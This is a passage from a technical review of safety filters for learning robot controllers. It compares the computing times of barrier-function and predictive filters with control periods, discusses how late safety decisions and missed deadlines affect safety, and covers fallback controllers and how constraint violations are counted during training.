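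The search takes a lot of computation. Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, simulated a car with four state variables and planned 2.5 seconds ahead, in 50 steps of 50 milliseconds. With two controls per step, the computer has to choose 100 numbers, compared with two for a filter that looks one step ahead. Their version also solves a second problem of similar size to find how much constraint violation is unavoidable, so that the car can recover if something pushes it out of its lane. According to Knoedler and colleagues, the computing time for this type of planning typically grows with the cube of the horizon, so looking twice as far ahead takes about eight times as long.

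Disturbances make the planning harder still. In robust predictive control, the plan has to work for every disturbance within the assumed limits, so the computer has to choose both a route and a rule for correcting deviations from it. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a pendulum, which has only two state variables. Each calculation took 5.2 seconds on average, while the pendulum's controller had to choose an action every 50 milliseconds.

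### Measured times and control periods

The fastest industrial controllers issue commands thousands of times a second, legged robots about a hundred times, and slow vehicles perhaps ten times. The table compares published computing times with control periods of 1, 10 and 100 milliseconds. It also includes measurements from two more papers. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) simulated a miniature race car among nine obstacles. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) timed CBF filters on random problems with one safety constraint and 32 control inputs.

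| Filter and test | Typical time (ms) | Longest time given (ms) | Control period in the test (ms) | Typical time fits into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF filter with stored formulas, electric motor (Wabersich) | 0.015 to 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.15 | 1 ms |
| CBF filter, special algorithm (Autenrieb) | 0.054 | – | – | 1 ms |
| CBF filter, general QP solvers (Autenrieb) | 0.51 to 0.52 | – | – | 1 ms |
| Neural approximation, car (Didier, 2022) | 3.04 | – | 50 | 10 ms |
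| CBF filter, chain of five pendulums (Wabersich) | 3.4 | – | 100 | 10 ms |
| Filter with an 80-step plan, linear car model (Wabersich) | 5.95 | – | 50 | 10 ms |
| Neural approximation, race car, when it changes an action (Didier and Zeilinger) | 37 | – | 20 | 100 ms |
| Learned robust filter, pendulum (Li) | 145 | 256 | 50 | None |
| Predictive filter, car (Didier, 2022) | 176.5 | – | 50 | None |
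| Predictive filter, race car (Didier and Zeilinger) | 500 | – | 20 | None |
| Robust predictive control, pendulum (Li) | 5,196 | 42,169 | 50 | None |

CBF filters are fast enough for almost any machine, if someone has found a valid barrier function. The predictive filters for nonlinear models were too slow for the systems they were tested on. Even the shortest calculation by the 2022 car filter took 72.5 milliseconds, which is longer than its control period. A car moving at 5 meters per second travels almost 90 centimeters during an average calculation.

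These times depend as much on the software as on the filters. Didier and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran their slow filters with Ipopt, a general-purpose solver. Wabersich and colleagues planned 80 steps ahead in about 6 milliseconds with a linear model and a solver designed for real-time control. The often large gap between a predictive filter and its neural approximation would probably shrink if the predictive filter used a better solver. Only the motor filter ran on control hardware. The others ran on ordinary computers and would take longer on a small processor on board a robot.

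### Why the slowest calculation matters most

A filter has to meet its deadline at every step, so a low average time is not enough. A filter that checks 100 commands a second makes 360,000 decisions an hour. If it is late once in every 10,000, it misses 36 deadlines an hour.

The average is misleading partly because slow calculations tend to come when the machine is close to danger. Li and colleagues' robust predictive controller took up to 42 seconds, which is more than 800 control periods. They explain that when the pendulum is already outside the safe set, the solver has great difficulty determining that no safe plan exists. In Autenrieb and colleagues' tests, a standard solver failed on seven of 1,920 solvable problems, all of them close to the point at which the actuators could only just satisfy the safety constraint.

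Didier and Zeilinger's filter for the race car shows the same pattern. It takes 0.26 milliseconds to approve a safe action and typically 37 milliseconds to replace an unsafe one. If the learner proposes a safe action 95% of the time, the average is about 2 milliseconds, a tenth of the 20-millisecond control period. However, a typical replacement takes almost twice the control period. At 3 meters a second, the car covers 11 centimeters in that time, more than its own length. The car avoided all the obstacles in simulation, but the simulation pauses the car while the filter computes each action.

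A learner will probably trigger the slow calculations more often than these averages suggest, because it often has to approach the limits of the safe set to try unexplored actions. An ordinary controller can keep away from those limits. None of these studies timed a filter on a physical machine while it was learning.

### Getting the same answer with less work

Mestres and colleagues reduce the number of QPs that the computer has to solve. At the solution of a QP, only some constraints are active, meaning that they hold with exact equality and actually restrict the action. In the example with the robot and the person, the single constraint is active when the learner drives too fast towards the person and inactive otherwise. If the computer knows the active set, it can ignore the other constraints and calculate the action from a formula. For active constraints of the form Bᵀu + a = 0, the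 formula is

λ = (BᵀR⁻¹B)⁻¹(Bᵀk + a), u = k − R⁻¹Bλ,

where k is the learner's proposal and R weights the different inputs. With one constraint and equal weights, it reduces to the formula in the example.

Finding the active set is the difficult part, because ten constraints have 1,024 possible active sets and the 72 constraints of the three quadrotors have more than 10²¹. But a machine moves only a little in one control period, so the active set usually stays the same. The computer therefore reuses the previous active set and quickly checks that no entry of λ is negative and that the resulting action satisfies all the other constraints. If either check fails, it calls the solver. In a simulated flight of 2,000 steps, the quadrotors needed the solver only 112 times, and the average computing time fell by a factor of 6.74. An aircraft controller had to search for a new active set at only eight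 of 3,000 steps.

The guarantee still holds in full, because Mestres and colleagues prove that the action is always the same as the one from the QP. The proof assumes that the QP has a solution. To ensure this for the aircraft, they relaxed the constraints and penalized violations, which weakens the guarantee in that example. The worst case does not improve, however. On 112 steps, the computer ran the tests and then the solver, which took about 9% longer than before, by a rough calculation from the published averages. These steps also tend to occur when a new obstacle starts to restrict the machine.

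Autenrieb and colleagues address the worst case directly, for filters with one safety constraint and a fixed range for each actuator. Their algorithm gradually turns up a single number λ, which represents how strongly the filter corrects the proposed command. Each input follows

uᵢ(λ) = kᵢ + λaᵢ/wᵢ, held within the limits of actuator i,

where aᵢ is the effect of the input on the safety margin and wᵢ the penalty for changing it. As λ rises, every actuator moves in the direction that increases safety until it reaches its limit. Between these events the safety margin grows in a straight line, so the computer can jump from one event to the next and calculate exactly where the constraint is first satisfied. Each actuator can cause at most two events, one when it leaves the wrong end of its range and one when it reaches the right end. With n inputs, there are never more than 2n events. If all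 actuators have reached their limits and the constraint still fails, the algorithm has proved that no safe action exists.

For 32 inputs, the limit is 64 events, and at most 39 occurred. The algorithm took about a tenth as long as the general solvers and solved all the problems on which one of them had failed. Autenrieb and colleagues also simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces and a 10-millisecond control period. The pilot's target would have taken the angle of attack to 0.412 radians, past the limit of 0.24. The filter changed the command at 1,088 of 2,200 steps and kept the angle within the limit at every recorded step.

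Autenrieb and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the exact solution of the QP in a limited number of steps. They note that this doesn't establish a worst-case computing time, which depends on the processor and the compiled program, or prove that the aircraft stays safe between control steps. Because rounding errors can also make an unsafe action look safe when the margin is tiny, they propose a separate check with strict error bounds, which reports an action as safe, the problem as unsolvable, or the case as undecided. The algorithm handles only one safety constraint, which is a more serious limitation for a robot among many obstacles. Mestres and colleagues' method still applies there, but it has no comparable limit on the number of steps.

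Wabersich and colleagues start from a set in which a linear system can remain, and turn it into a barrier function. They define h(x) as 1 − γ(x), where γ(x) is the factor by which the set would have to grow or shrink for x to lie exactly on its edge. A state four-fifths of the way from the center to the edge has γ = 0.8 and h = 0.2. The filter then requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) · h(current state).

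When s is 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step, here from 0.2 to 0.16. When s is 1, the filter intervenes only at the edge of the safe set. Engineers can therefore use well-established methods for computing safe sets and still adjust how early the filter acts. For the chain of five pendulums, which has ten state variables, one such method found a safe set in about a second, while a classical one had not finished after 24 hours.

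For a real electric motor, they solved the QP in advance for all possible states and commands. This produced 127 regions, each with a simple formula. In operation, the computer finds the region that contains the current state and command, then applies its formula. Searching all 127 regions takes at most 28.04 microseconds, leaving about 122 microseconds of the 150-microsecond control period for other work. This is the only filter in the table with a worst-case computing time for its actual hardware, and it keeps the full guarantee of the original QP for the linear model. However, the motor model has only two state variables. Wabersich and colleagues recommend this approach for systems with few dimensions, and expect times of milliseconds for systems with 10 to 50 dimensions.

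Engineers have written special solvers for larger problems on small processors. TinyMPC, a solver for predictive control on microcontrollers, does the slow matrix inversions in advance and stores the results, so each iteration consists mostly of multiplications and additions. The iterations approach the exact solution gradually. If the deadline comes first, the processor can use the latest plan, but that plan may still break a constraint slightly, and the exact solution's guarantee no longer applies.

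### Simulating one backup policy

In the method of Knoedler and colleagues, engineers choose a backup policy in advance, such as "brake and hover", so the computer doesn't have to search for an escape plan as a predictive filter does. In every control period, the computer simulates what would happen if the backup policy took over now and records the worst violation along the way. This value serves as a barrier function, which a small QP uses to correct the learner's action. The time for the QP does not depend on how far ahead the computer simulates. The method requires no grid or training, so engineers can change the model at any time.

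They tested the method on a small quadcopter. Each calculation simulated 64 different disturbances for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, and a laptop repeated this 100 times a second. The method also worked in simulation on a model of an F-16 fighter with 16 state variables, which is far too many to handle on a grid.

The guarantee becomes weaker because the filter protects the machine only against the 64 disturbances it has tried, which may not include the worst one, and only for as long as the simulation lasts. On a simulated Segway, looking 5 seconds ahead made the safe set appear too large, and the vehicle broke its constraint, while looking 10 seconds ahead was enough. An engineer who shortens the simulation to meet a deadline may thus make the filter unsafe without any sign of an error. With a shorter horizon, a predictive filter whose plans must end in a known safe set instead finds fewer valid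 plans and becomes more cautious.

A backup policy can also be combined with slower reasoning. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to predict hazards, such as a loose ceiling lamp that is about to fall. The filter checks a prescribed backup maneuver against the lamp's predicted positions and keeps using the latest accepted prediction until a new one arrives, so the model does not have to finish within a control period. The guarantee covers only objects on a list that the engineers draw up beforehand.

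### Neural networks in place of the search

A neural network takes about the same time for every input, which makes it useful for meeting deadlines. But how much of the safety guarantee remains depends on which part of the calculation the network replaces.

Didier and colleagues replace the first of their two optimization problems with a network trained on nearly 11 million solved examples to estimate how far a state is from safety. The filter then needs to look only one step ahead and choose an action that reduces the estimated distance fast enough. The filter's average computation time fell from 176.5 to 3.04 milliseconds, a factor of 58.

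The version that achieved this figure gives up recursive feasibility, because it uses a hand-tuned rule for how fast the distance must fall, and at some step there may be no action that satisfies the rule. A version that keeps recursive feasibility took 4.6 milliseconds with the same network, which is 39 times as fast as the original. Both times fit easily within the 50-millisecond control period, so speed is little reason to choose the version without recursive feasibility, though that version does interfere less with the driver.

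Even the version with recursive feasibility no longer guarantees that the car stays within its limits. Didier and colleagues prove that the car's state approaches a region around the safe set, and that this region is larger when the network is less accurate. In their simulations, a car with a poorly trained network did not return to its lane. Engineers can compensate by training the network with stricter limits than the real ones, but they need to know the network's largest error, which they can usually only estimate from samples.

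Didier and Zeilinger later extended the proof to cover outside disturbances, with the same kind of guarantee. They also measured how network errors affect the filter's corrections inside the safe set. With a network deliberately made too small, these corrections were 9.3 times as large as the exact filter's. Training the network to recognize how deep inside the safe set a state lies reduced the ratio to 3.5. Correcting safe actions doesn't harm the machine, but it limits exploration because the learner can't find out what those actions would have done.

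The preparation takes far longer than any control period. For the race car, collecting the training data took 20 hours and the validation data 16 hours, both on 48 processor cores, and training took another 2.2 hours. If the obstacles or the car change, the engineers may have to repeat much of this work.

Li and colleagues keep a strict guarantee by using the network only to suggest a route. The filter then checks whether the pendulum can follow this route to safety under every permitted disturbance, by solving a separate optimization problem of a kind that computers can solve reliably. If the check succeeds, the filter allows the learner's action and stores the plan. If it fails, the filter continues with the last plan that passed. A bad network makes the filter reject safe actions, but it cannot make an unsafe action pass. Li and colleagues confirmed this indirectly by training a second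 network only to reach the safe region as quickly as possible. With the same check, this network produced a much smaller safe set.

This filter was about 36 times as fast as robust predictive control, and its longest calculation took less than twice its average time, compared with eight times for the original. But the average of 145 milliseconds was almost three control periods, and the longest calculation took more than five. This computer was therefore too slow to control the pendulum in real time with the filter, so the guarantee holds only in theory.

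Approximating a safety filter with a neural network does not always save much time. In Wabersich and colleagues' car example, the exact filter took 5.95 milliseconds per step and the neural version took 5.47, but the neural version replaced a strict guarantee with one that allows small errors. A graphics processor can evaluate the neural version on many states at once, which made each evaluation 128 times as fast.

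### Filters in thousands of simulations

Many robots now learn in simulators that run thousands of copies of the robot in parallel. Engineers often include the safety filter in these simulations, even though simulated collisions do no damage, so that the policy learns under the same constraints it will face on the real robot. Each copy then needs its own filter calculation at every step.

Suppose one QP takes half a millisecond to solve, as with the general solvers in Autenrieb and colleagues' tests. A single robot with a 10-millisecond control period has plenty of time for that. With 4,096 simulated robots, each step takes about two seconds of solver time, and one simulated second of 100 steps takes nearly three and a half minutes. Several processor cores can share the work, but the graphics processors that make these simulators fast are poorly suited to it. They are most efficient when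 they perform the same operations for all robots at once. A numerical solver needs more iterations for some robots than for others, so the whole group may have to wait for the slowest.

Mestres and colleagues tested their method on this problem by training a simulated agent to reach a target among circular obstacles, with 4,096 copies running in parallel and a filter on every action. Using the stored active set made each training iteration considerably faster than solving every QP, and the advantage grew with the number of obstacles. An earlier method, CBF-RL, allowed only one constraint because its creators found QP solvers impractical during training. If the quadrotors' rate of solver calls applied here, about 230 of the 4,096 agents would still need the solver at each step.

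The filter has no deadline in a simulator, because the simulation can pause until the filter finishes. But a slow filter adds hours of computing, which leads engineers to simplify the constraints, as CBF-RL does. An approximate filter may be acceptable in simulation, where a missed violation does no physical damage, as long as an exact filter checks the actions once the policy controls a real machine.

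## What happens when a safety decision arrives late

A simulator can pause while a safety filter runs, but a real robot keeps moving. If a wheeled robot is driving towards a wall at 2 meters a second and its filter takes 200 milliseconds to check a command, the robot is 40 cm closer to the wall when the command reaches the motors than when the sensors measured the distance. The filter's decision, even if correct for the measured distance, may be wrong for the current one.

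The robot also needs commands while the filter is computing. With a control period of 10 milliseconds, 20 periods pass before the filter's output arrives. The controller can repeat its last command, which keeps the robot driving towards the wall. It can send nothing, which lets a car coast but makes a legged robot collapse. Or it can switch to a fallback such as an emergency stop, which suits a slow robot on a dry floor but not a truck on ice.

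Engineers can often make up for a delay by keeping the robot further from danger, but this rules out states the learner could otherwise have explored.

### How much room a delay takes up

To stop, the robot needs a distance of

d = vτ + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, τ the delay and a the deceleration when it brakes. Braking at 4 meters per second squared from 2 meters a second takes 0.5 meters. A delay of 10 milliseconds adds 0.02 meters, and a delay of 200 milliseconds adds 0.4 meters. If the filter ignored the longer delay, it would order the robot to brake 0.5 meters from the wall. The brakes would engage at 0.1 meters, and the robot would hit the wall at about 1.8 meters a second.

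The table shows how this affects exploration in a square room with 3-meter sides. The robot may drive in any direction, so at full speed it has to stay at least its stopping distance away from every wall.

| Delay | Stopping distance at 2 m/s | Area open at full speed | Top speed towards a wall 0.5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 m | 4.00 m² | 2.00 m/s |
| 10 ms | 0.52 m | 3.84 m² | 1.96 m/s |
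| 50 ms | 0.60 m | 3.24 m² | 1.81 m/s |
| 200 ms | 0.90 m | 1.44 m² | 1.35 m/s |

A 10-millisecond delay hardly matters here, but a 200-millisecond delay puts almost two-thirds of the area off limits. The robot can still approach the walls by slowing down, but halving its speed only halves the distance lost to the delay, whereas it cuts the braking distance to a quarter. At any speed below 1.6 meters a second, a robot with a 200-millisecond delay travels farther during the delay than while braking.

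These figures assume the robot holds its speed during the delay. If its last command was to accelerate at 2 meters per second squared and the controller keeps repeating it, the robot reaches 2.4 meters per second before it brakes and needs 1.16 meters to stop instead of 0.90.

A wide safety margin is a bigger drawback for a learner than for an ordinary controller, because the learner often has the most to find out near the edge of the safe set. Designers of a slow safety check must therefore accept either more risk or less exploration.

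### What late actions cost a learner

Experiments with delay in reinforcement learning have mostly measured lost reward rather than safety. In 2020, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* trained two algorithms on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. The simulator imitated latency by carrying out each action up to 20 time steps late, and low throughput by repeating each action for several steps. Reward fell as the delay or the number of repeats grew. The quadruped tolerated repeated actions better than the cart or the two-legged walker, although it has more joints to control, and the humanoid tolerated them worst. The paper attributes these differences to stability, since a machine that does not easily fall over can go longer without a new command.

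The same experiments also delayed the reward signal, which the algorithms use only for learning. This did much less harm than delaying actions, and on most tasks reward dropped significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps. The difference supports distinguishing computation done between trials from computation done within a control period. The paper lists safety checks as one cause of delay and counts constraint violations in a separate experiment, but its delay tests measured only reward.

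*RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem on a real machine. A motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging from its end, and the controller has to swing the pendulum upright and balance it, sending a new command every 20 milliseconds. The paper compares four learning methods. One of them, TD3, trains a network that outputs an action directly. The other three use a model of the pendulum to plan ahead, and each took longer than 20 milliseconds to do so. To avoid gaps between commands, the planner produced several actions at once, and the motor carried them out from a buffer while the computer worked on the next plan.

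| Method | Computing time | Actions needed per plan | Training until success | Time to swing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no planning) | 16 ms | 1 | 53 min | 2.45 s |
| RT-HCP (physics model) | 36 ms | 2 | 20 min | 1.67 s |
| RT-TDMPC (learned model) | 47 ms | 3 | 33 min | 2.28 s |
| RT-PETS (several learned models) | 156 ms | 8 | – | Never succeeded |

RT-PETS predicted the pendulum's motion better than RT-TDMPC, yet it never got the pendulum upright. El Asri and colleagues blame its computing time, which meant that each plan ran for 160 milliseconds without a correction. The comparison does not isolate this cause, because RT-PETS also lacks the long-term reward estimate that the other two planners use, and each method's results came from a single trained policy. TD3, the fastest method, always met the deadline but needed more than twice as much training as RT-HCP, so some planning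 was worth its computing time.

This experiment also measured only reward and task success. To make such a controller safe, a filter would have to certify all eight actions in a plan before the first one starts, and account for prediction errors that build up along the way.

### More decisions, but not fresher ones

A slow calculation can still supply an action in every control period if several copies run at staggered times. With a period of 10 milliseconds, a calculation that takes 40 milliseconds needs four processors. Riemer and colleagues tested this in Game Boy and Atari games that ran at about 60 frames a second. In Tetris, ordinary controllers with a million or more parameters did no better than random play, because the pieces landed before the controller had acted. With staggering, even a network of about a billion parameters earned far more reward. However, the number of copies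 grew in proportion to the computing time, and each copy needed its own processor core, which a small robot could not easily provide.

Every action still depends on a state that is 40 milliseconds old. The robot heading for the wall would need 8 cm of extra room with one processor or with four. In Riemer and colleagues' analysis, the worst-case reward lost to this staleness grows at least in proportion to

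1 − pᵏ

per action, where k is the number of environment steps that the calculation takes. The number p describes predictability: it is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If p is 0.99, the expression is 0.01 for a delay of one step and 0.18 for a delay of 20. If the environment is fully predictable, p is 1 and the loss vanishes, because the controller can work out where it will be when the action takes effect. The games bore this out. Large, slow networks beat human players at Krull, which is fairly predictable, but struggled at Boxing, where the opponent moves at random.

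Computers can also parallelize the work inside a single network. A neural network normally computes its layers one after another, so if each layer takes one control period, a five-layer network takes five periods to produce an action. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) ran all the layers at once, each on a different observation, like stations on an assembly line. The network then produces an action every period, but each action still comes from an observation five periods old.

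To reduce the delay, Anokin and colleagues added shortcuts that let recent observations skip layers. The newest observation can then influence the action after one period, though it passes through only one layer of processing. With the best type of shortcut for each group of tasks, the networks earned on average 79% of an undelayed network's reward on simulated walking and running, 52% on small Atari-style games and 96% on simple grid mazes. On one running task, they trained the delayed network to imitate an undelayed policy that scored 11,000. It reached about 7,600, no better than when it learned by itself, so the limited processing of recent observations probably explains the gap, rather than the learning algorithm.

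The gain in speed depends on the hardware. Running the layers in parallel made a 100-layer network 350% faster on a graphics processor, but a 10-layer network only 6% faster on an ordinary processor. Like Riemer and colleagues, Anokin and colleagues measured reward, not safety.

Parallel hardware improves safety more when it shortens the check itself. The filter of Knoedler and colleagues simulates a backup policy under 64 disturbances, and 64 processors could run one simulation each. But each simulation has 50 steps that must run in order, so adding processors can shorten the check only so far.

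### Deciding how long to compute

A controller could also take more time only for the decisions that need it. In the June 2026 experiments of Muppidi and colleagues, a network chose search times of one to four frames while a reflex policy kept playing. Compared with the best fixed time, this raised the score by 65% in Tetris and by about 10% in Pac-Man and Snake. Choosing at random did worse than any fixed time, so the improvement came from choosing the search times well, not merely from varying them.

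In Pac-Man, the network selected short searches when a ghost was near and long ones when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it selected the longest searches on crowded boards, where one misplaced piece can end the game. Danger can thus be a reason to search for less time or more, depending on how fast the situation is changing. Safety filters cannot adjust their computing time this way. As the timings in the previous section show, their calculations tend to take longest near the edge of the safe set, even if the machine is moving fast.

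Muppidi and colleagues then ran the game on one graphics processor and the search on another, in 45 combinations of game, processor and frame rate. At nine frames a second, scores stayed close to those in simulation. The slowest of the three processor types missed many deadlines at the highest frame rates, so the learned search times work only if the hardware is fast enough. The experiments recorded scores and deadlines, but in a physical machine the reflex policy would have control for up to three frames out of four and would need its own safety check.

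### Checking the state in which the action will take effect

If engineers know the delay, the filter can allow for it by prediction. The computer has a record of every command that it has sent and that has yet to take effect, so it can estimate where the machine will be when the next command arrives. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, turned this into an algorithm for CBF filters. For a delay of n control periods, the computer

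1. measures the current state,
2. simulates the last n commands, which are still on their way, to find the state after the delay,
3. solves the usual QP at that future state,
4. and adds the resulting command to the record, dropping the oldest.

This prediction is less cautious than a fixed margin. Suppose the robot is moving towards the wall at 1.6 meters a second and the commands sent in the last 200 milliseconds were all to brake. A fixed margin that assumes constant speed during the delay requires 0.64 meters of free space. The prediction includes the braking already commanded and requires only 0.32 meters. When the robot is driving at a constant speed, the two methods agree, because a new braking command still takes effect only after the delay.

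Singletary and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe if the model is accurate and the machine is safe during the first n periods, when no new command can have an effect. They tested their filters on a detailed real-time simulation of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without active control. The filter had to keep the Segway within half a meter of a fixed point. An ordinary filter succeeded at 40 commands a second but failed at 20, and it also failed when the commands took effect 30 milliseconds late. A more robust version, which requires the safety condition to hold for a whole set of states around the estimated one, kept the Segway within the limit.

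This experiment measured safety, which the experiments with games and pendulums did not, and it shows that a delay of a few hundredths of a second can make a working filter fail. However, it was a simulation of a single vehicle and involved no learning. Delay is also harder to handle in an unstable machine, and the 2020 experiments with the quadruped suggest that a stable one would tolerate more.

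### The limits of prediction

Even a perfect model of the robot does not predict what other people will do. Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, examined an automated car that follows a car with a human driver. The filter limits the automated car's speed v to twice the gap d per second, so at 20 meters a second the gap must be at least 10 meters. The commanded acceleration u has to satisfy

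u ≤ 2(v₁ − v) + 3(2d − v) + p(v),

where v₁ is the speed of the car in front and p(v) accounts for air and rolling resistance. They simulated a delay of one second in the powertrain, at the upper end of the range they give for passenger cars. The source of this delay is mechanical, but a delay from computing would enter the equations in the same way.

Without a correction, the automated car broke the limit even while the car in front drove at a constant speed. With a prediction that the car in front would hold its speed, the automated car stayed safe until the human driver in front braked. The prediction was then wrong for a second at a time, and the automated car broke the limit again.

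Molnar and colleagues restored safety by assuming the worst. If the car in front can brake at up to 2.5 meters per second squared, then after one second it may be 2.5 meters a second slower and 1.25 meters closer than predicted. The filter subtracts both amounts before it applies the condition. From their formula, the smallest gap at a steady speed then grows by

ā τ / 3 + ā τ² / 2,

where ā is the assumed braking limit and τ the delay. For a delay of one second this comes to about 2.1 meters, and for a tenth of a second to about 10 cm. Part of the margin grows with the square of the delay, because the other driver has more time both to slow down and to cover the wrong distance.

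Engineers may also misjudge the delay. If a filter assumes 150 milliseconds and the true delay is 200, its estimate of the robot's position is 10 cm too far from the wall. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) treats such errors as a disturbance of limited size and adds a safety term to cover it. The term can shrink exponentially with distance from the edge of the safe set, so the filter is more restrictive near the edge and hardly interferes in the middle.

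A late filter may also require more than the machine can deliver. If the robot needs to brake at 5 meters per second squared and its brakes manage only 4, the QP has no solution. Kiss and colleagues derive a condition for checking whether the safety constraint, including the extra safety terms, and the actuator limits can always be satisfied together. Engineers can use it to find such conflicts during design. A larger error in the delay requires larger safety terms, which makes the condition harder to meet.

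### When the delay varies

To use the prediction methods, engineers need to know how old an action will be when it takes effect, but computing time often changes from one step to the next. They can make the delay constant by holding every command until the worst-case delay has passed. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, object that this makes every command as late as the slowest one. They calculate the delay by adding up the times for observing, computing and applying an action, then rounding up to a whole number of control periods. With a period of 10 milliseconds, for example, 8 milliseconds to observe, 15 to compute and 4 to apply add up to 27 milliseconds, which rounds up to a delay of three periods.

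The controller does not know this delay in advance, so it sends a table of actions. If the message arrives after three periods, the machine uses the third row, working through its entries until the next message arrives. If the row runs out, the machine repeats the last action. In simulated walking and running tasks, some with delays recorded on a real WiFi network, this method earned more reward than existing methods on all but one benchmark. Wikman and colleagues did not measure safety. A filter would have to certify every action the machine might use, so a table with ten rows and ten columns could require 100 checks instead of one.

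An occasional missed deadline isn't necessarily dangerous, but the risk depends on how close together the misses are as well as their average number. The earlier filter checks 100 commands a second and misses 36 deadlines an hour. If the misses are far apart, the robot moving at 2 meters a second travels 2 cm on an old command each time. If all 36 come in a row, it travels 72 cm. Misses can cluster like this because whatever makes one calculation slow, such as a nearby obstacle, is usually still there at the next step.

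Engineers who design real-time systems therefore limit the misses within any short stretch. *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes "weakly-hard" constraints, which allow at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive calculations. With m = 2 and K = 10, the robot can never miss more than two deadlines in a row, so it needs only 4 cm of extra room. The paper assumes that the machine repeats its last command after a miss, and it describes a way to check whether the machine stays safe under every permitted pattern of misses. It also notes that shorter control periods improve control when every calculation is on time, but leave less time for each calculation and so can cause more misses.

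### A simple controller in reserve

All these methods still need the complicated calculation to finish eventually. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for upgrading control software on running systems, keeps the machine safe even if the calculation never finishes. It has two controllers. The complex one, which would be the learner in safe exploration, performs well but is unverified. The simple one performs modestly, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe when starting from any state in a certain region. A small decision module chooses which controller's command goes to the motors.

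In every control period, the simple controller computes its command first. If the complex controller also delivers a command before the deadline, the decision module checks that carrying it out would leave the machine inside the proven region. If the command is late or fails the check, the simple controller's command goes out instead. The region often has the form

xᵀPx ≤ 1,

an ellipsoid around a safe operating point, where x is the state and P is a matrix that engineers work out beforehand. For a drone with twelve state variables, testing one state takes about 150 multiplications, which even a small processor finishes in far less than a millisecond.

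Suppose the simple controller for the robot approaching the wall only brakes. It is ready in every 10-millisecond period, so the robot needs 0.52 meters to stop, however long the learner computes. Without this controller, the robot would need 0.90 meters if the learner took 200 milliseconds. With it, the safety margin depends on the simple controller's response time, which engineers can measure and limit much more easily than the learner's computing time.

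Missed deadlines reduce exploration because each one switches the robot to a controller that only brakes. A learner that always needs 200 milliseconds would hardly explore at all. The engineers could let the robot continue on the learner's previous command for as long as the decision module still finds it safe. Late answers would then interrupt exploration only near the edge of the region. The region may also be small, because the learner must stay where the simple controller can take over, and a simple controller usually recovers from fewer states than a good one could.

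The proof also assumes that the simple controller and the decision module always run on time. If they share a processor with the learner, a long learning update can delay them, so engineers have to give them priority or a separate processor. In this design, a safety filter that can miss its deadline would be treated like the learner, with the simple controller as its backup. Some predictive filters already have a similar backup, since they can follow the rest of their last valid plan.

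### Machines that can wait

Many systems change so slowly that a late safety decision doesn't matter much. The 2020 investigation mentions industrial processes that receive a new command only every few hours. A delay matters only as much as the system can change during the calculation. If the temperature in a tank can rise by at most half a degree per minute, a safety calculation that takes 30 seconds requires a margin of a quarter of a degree.

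A fast machine can also wait if it has somewhere safe to do so. Wang, Liang and colleagues describe an intersection without traffic lights, where cars message a central manager that decides the order in which they cross. They proved that cars on conflicting routes never enter the intersection together, however late the messages are. Late messages make cars wait longer, and every car is guaranteed to get across eventually only if the delay has a known upper limit. In their traffic simulations, the system did much better than a traditional intersection as long as the longest delay was about half a second or less.

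The car still has to stop before it can wait. At 15 meters a second, braking at 4 meters per second squared, it needs about 28 meters to stop, so it has to start braking at that distance unless permission to cross has already arrived. A robot arm or a slow rover can stop almost anywhere, so a learner controlling one has plenty of time for its safety calculations. A running robot can't stop in mid-stride, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying while its computer calculates.

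## Violations counted during learning, in simulation and on robots

The delay experiments do not measure how often a learner violates safety constraints during training. Proofs and computing times do not provide that number either, so finding it requires training the learner and counting the violations.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released in 2019, made it common to count violations during learning. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in an area full of hazards, and each step it spends in a hazard or in contact with an obstacle adds to its cost. A trial lasts 1,000 steps, and the original experiments set a limit of 25 on the average cost per trial. Ray and colleagues recorded the average cost of the current policy and the cost rate, which is the total cost since training began divided by the number of steps.

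These two measures can rank learners in opposite orders. Suppose training lasts 10,000 trials. One learner incurs a cost of 100 in each trial of the first half and none afterwards, while another incurs 25 in every trial. The first learner ends with the safer policy, but its cost rate is 0.05, twice that of the second. If each unsafe step costs 1, even the second learner takes 250,000 unsafe steps during training, although it never exceeds the limit.

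In the 2019 experiments, algorithms without a constraint earned the most reward and far exceeded the limit. Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms roughly met the limit by the end of training but earned much less reward. CPO is designed to keep every policy within the limit, but it did this less well than the Lagrangian methods. All these algorithms learned where hazards were by entering them. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because many newer methods start with a safe policy or a model and try to avoid violations altogether.

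Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) object in *OOPSIEVERSE* that Safety-Gymnasium (the successor to Safety Gym) and several related benchmarks all measure safety by abstract costs. Their simulation of 32 household tasks instead estimates physical damage. Every object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a force, temperature or amount of liquid exceeds what the object tolerates; an egg, for example, tolerates less force than a pan.

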